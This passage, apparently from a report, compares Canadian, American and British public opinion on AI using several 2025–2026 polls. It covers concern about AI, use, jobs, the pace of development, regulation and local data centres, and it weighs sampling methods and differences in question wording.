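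Many people would object to any large industrial site a few blocks from home, so opposition to a data centre there isn't necessarily opposition to AI. The Institute didn't ask about a warehouse or a factory for comparison. Still, some objections are specific to data centres. Two-thirds told the Institute that data centres are bad for energy and environmental sustainability, and 81% told Leger they were concerned about higher household electricity bills.

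More respondents said data centres are bad for job creation (52%) than good for it (16%). Building and running the centres creates jobs, so many of the 52% were probably thinking of the jobs that the AI running in them might replace.

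## How do Canadian views compare with American and British ones?

Canadians worry about AI roughly as much as Americans do, and probably a little more than Britons. The clearest difference is that in 2025, Canadians were much more likely than Americans to trust their own country to regulate AI. Comparisons between countries are most reliable when one pollster asks the same question in each, as Ipsos and the Pew Research Center, an American non-profit, have done.

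### The same questions in all three countries

In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 45% in Canada and 39% in the United Kingdom (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*).

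Pew's interviewers dialled random telephone numbers in Canada and the UK. They interviewed 1,024 people in Canada and 1,006 in the UK between February and April, with margins of error of 3.6 and 4.1 points, according to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025). The American figure comes from 5,023 members of a panel that Pew recruits by writing to random home addresses. They answered in June, nearly all of them online. People can volunteer for the Angus Reid Forum but not for Pew's samples. Those Pew selects can still refuse, however, and Pew puts the overall response rate for the American survey at 3%.

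The five-point gap between Americans and Canadians has a margin of error of 3.9 points, and the six-point gap between Canadians and Britons has a margin of 5.5, so both are only just larger than chance could easily produce. The survey method could also explain some of the gap between Americans and Canadians, since people may sound more positive to a live telephone interviewer than on a screen. But a telephone effect should appear at every age, and this gap was mostly among people under 50. Among adults under 35, 47% of Americans and 36% of Canadians were mainly concerned. The gap was just as wide among those aged 35 to 49, but only three points among those aged 50 and over.

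Of the 32 countries in Ipsos's *AI Monitor* (2026), Canada had the smallest share of people who were excited by AI products and services and, tied with Australia, the largest share who were nervous about them. Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 people under 75 online in each country between 20 March and 3 April 2026. It gives each national figure a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a difference of less than about five points between two countries doesn't mean much.

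| Question | Survey | Canada | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | 45% | 50% | 39% |
| More excited than concerned | Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | 9% | 10% | 13% |
| Trust own country to regulate AI effectively | Poushter and colleagues, 2025 | 64% | 44% | 57% |
| AI products and services make me nervous | Ipsos, 2026 | 67% | 64% | 62% |
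| AI products and services make me excited | Ipsos, 2026 | 26% | 33% | 29% |
| They have more benefits than drawbacks | Ipsos, 2026 | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| AI will make the job market worse in 3–5 years | Ipsos, 2026 | 57% | 55% | 56% |
| AI is likely to replace my current job in 5 years | Ipsos, 2026 | 20% | 25% | 22% |

Pew and Ipsos may disagree about Canada and the United States because they asked different questions. Pew asked whether concern or excitement was stronger, while Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately, so a person could report both. If more Americans than Canadians feel both strongly, the United States could score higher on Pew's measure of concern and on Ipsos's measure of excitement. The year between the surveys doesn't explain the disagreement. Excitement fell by five points in both countries between Ipsos's 2025 and 2026 surveys, so Americans were already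 more excited than Canadians in 2025.

Neither Canadians nor Americans are clearly more worried. Britons were slightly less worried than Canadians in both surveys, which makes that difference more believable.

American concern has barely changed since. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 Americans in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, though *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern is rising among the young. Two 37-country surveys appeared in September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports more optimism than concern across the countries as a whole, but high levels of worry in Western ones.

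### The closest American questions

The Institute's own questions have only rough American equivalents, and the samples differ too. The Institute and YouGov (2026) poll volunteers, whereas NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruits its panel from randomly selected households (AP-NORC, *Survey Methodology*, 2026). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) uses that panel to measure how often Americans use AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports the results of an October poll by NORC and the Associated Press. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 members of another randomly recruited panel.

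The Institute's known polls don't include a question about how fast AI should develop. The closest Canadian source is Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025), an online poll of 1,001 adults.

| Subject | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Angus Reid Institute, October 2025: 35% had not entered a prompt into an AI platform for personal use in three months | NORC, November 2025: 38% never use AI "for personal activities" in everyday life |
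| Jobs | Angus Reid Institute, May 2026: over ten years or so, AI will significantly reduce jobs 45%, significantly increase them 3%, have a mixed impact 41% | YouGov, February 2026: AI will decrease the number of jobs 63%, increase it 7%, have no effect 12% |
| Pace | Research Co., June–July 2025: slow development down 49%, continue as quickly as possible 24%, abandon it 13% | Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026: AI is developing too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
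| Regulation | Angus Reid Institute, May 2026: governments "must heavily regulate" AI 68%, leave it to companies 16% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: government has done too little to regulate AI 68%, about the right amount 22%, too much 8% |
| Data centres | Angus Reid Institute, May 2026: oppose one within a few blocks of home 68%, support 15% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026: oppose new ones "in your area" 61%, support 14%, neither 25% |

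### Use

There is no good evidence that Canadians use AI more or less than Americans. The two surveys on personal use took place within two weeks of each other, and the three-point difference between their results is within the margin of error of about 3.7 points. The surveys also differ in method. The Institute's narrow definition of use should raise its figure for non-use, but its reliance on online volunteers should lower it.

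Daily use was also similar. In November 2025, 21% of Americans told NORC that they used AI every day in their personal lives, and in October 20% of Canadians were using it daily at work or at home. The Canadian figure includes people who use AI only for work, so daily personal use may have been a little higher in the United States. But NORC's question doesn't limit use to typing prompts, so the American figure may include some uses that the Canadian poll left out.

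American estimates of AI use differ more from one another than from Canadian ones. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March 2026 how often people had used "or interacted with" AI in the past month, only 16% said never, less than half of NORC's figure from November. Some people will have started using AI over the winter, but the broader wording probably explains much of the difference. By June and July, the share answering never had risen to 21%, and the share using AI almost every day had fallen from 22% to 16%. In Canada, heavy personal use rose between October and July. Because the questions differ so much, it is hard to tell whether use in the two countries diverged.

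The best comparison with Britain comes from Ipsos's questions about the effects of using AI. Among people with jobs, 45% in Britain, 46% in Canada and 49% in the United States said AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year. Among all adults, 35% in Britain, 34% in Canada and 36% in the United States said AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives. These questions don't measure use directly, but a large gap in use would probably have shown up in the answers.

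### Jobs

In the table, 63% of Americans expect fewer jobs, compared with 45% of Canadians. This gap isn't evidence of a difference in opinion, because YouGov apparently didn't offer Americans the "mixed impact" answer that the Institute offered Canadians. Among those who chose either more jobs or fewer, 90% of Americans and 94% of Canadians chose fewer.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center offered graded answers, and found that 26% of Americans expected AI to have a somewhat negative effect on employment over ten years and 32% expected a very negative one. The Canadian figure of 45% falls between the 32% and the combined 58%, about where it should be if the two publics agree and "significantly" means something between "somewhat" and "very". The difference in polling dates doesn't seem to matter much. YouGov's result had hardly changed since September 2025, and CBS News (2026) again found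 that most Americans expected fewer jobs in a poll taken two days after the Institute's May survey ended.

Ipsos asked the same question in all three countries and found almost identical shares expecting AI to worsen the job market. But only 11% of Canadians thought AI would improve it, compared with 14% of Britons and 18% of Americans, and the gap with the United States is too large to put down to chance. Yet Canadians were the least likely to think AI would replace their own job. That difference is less certain because the question applies only to people with jobs, so the samples are smaller.

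### Risk and pace

Research Co. asked Canadians about danger more directly than the Institute has. Half saw AI as "a threat" to humanity and 37% saw it as an opportunity. 71% were worried about AI causing an event that leads to the loss of human life. The last question covers anything from a fatal car crash to a catastrophe, so it can't show how many Canadians fear a large-scale disaster.

Canadians and Americans seem to have similar views on the pace of AI development. In Research Co.'s poll, 62% of Canadians wanted to either slow AI down or abandon it, while 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Research Co. reports no answer equivalent to "about right", so Canadians who were happy with the current pace had no obvious choice. The polls are also more than a year apart. Research Co. did its interviews around the start of July 2025 and published the results in September.

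Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, after the Institute's latest known polls and before the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report. The surge probably doesn't explain much of the American result, because Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) cites 71% from an Economist/YouGov poll published in May. The October figure is lower, but the polls used different samples and possibly different answer options, so the difference doesn't mean that people became calmer. Canadian opinion could have shifted after September without these polls detecting it.

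Ortutay and Sanders also report that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. In the closest Canadian result, from February, 86% agreed that they worried AI could act against human values. These results don't show whether Canadians or Americans are more afraid of losing control of AI, because the American question was about a goal that few people would call unimportant, while the Canadian one was about a personal fear.

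Canadians are more pessimistic than Americans about AI's effect on misinformation. Ipsos asked whether AI would make the amount of disinformation online better, worse or about the same, and 64% of Canadians said worse, compared with 59% of Britons and 54% of Americans. The ten-point gap between Canada and the United States is twice what chance would easily produce, and Ipsos used the same question, dates and type of sample in both countries.

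### Regulation and data centres

The matching figures of 68% on regulation are a coincidence, because the two polls asked different questions. The Institute asked how strict governments should be, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether government had done enough so far. An American who wants a few light rules could say that government has done too little and still reject heavy regulation. In both countries, however, these views had majority support on both sides of politics. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said government had done too little, and in Canada most Liberals and a bare majority of Conservatives wanted heavy regulation.

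Ipsos found nearly equal support in the three countries for requiring companies to disclose when their products use AI, with 83% of Canadians, 82% of Americans and 85% of Britons in favour.

In the 2025 survey by Poushter and colleagues, 23% of Canadians had little or no trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 30% of Britons and 47% of Americans. Even among Republicans, whose party held the White House, 54% trusted their country to do so, compared with 64% of Canadians. Americans were also 14 points less likely than Canadians to trust the European Union on AI, so part of the gap may come from Americans' general reluctance to trust regulators, or from their answering online rather than by telephone. These factors probably don't explain all of the 20-point difference in trust between Canadians and Americans on an identically worded question.

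Although 64% of Canadians trusted Canada to regulate AI, 74% told the Institute a year later that no government could keep up with it. These results need not conflict, because most of those who trusted Canada had only "some" trust, and a person can expect a government to regulate competently but late. The wording also matters a lot, since only 38% of Canadians told Research Co. that they trusted the federal government to "develop and manage" AI.

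The same problem makes national polls on this subject misleading. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of American voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while the Institute found that 74% of Canadians doubt any government in the world could move fast enough. Because the questions differ, the higher Canadian figure doesn't show that Canadians are more doubtful than Americans, and Pew found the reverse.

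American opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. It rose by about the same amount among the 1,241 people who took part both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise. The Institute's Canadian figure, 68% in May, is 19 points above the earlier American figure and 7 points above the later one. The Canadian question also asked about centres "within a few blocks", which is closer to home than "in your area", so the polls don't show that Canadians object more than Americans do.

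Canadians seem more troubled than Americans or Britons by AI's environmental impact. In the Ipsos survey, 26% of Canadians agreed that AI's potential benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 33% in Britain and 34% in the United States. The introduction to Ipsos's report puts agreement at two-thirds or more in every country, but the report's chart contradicts this.
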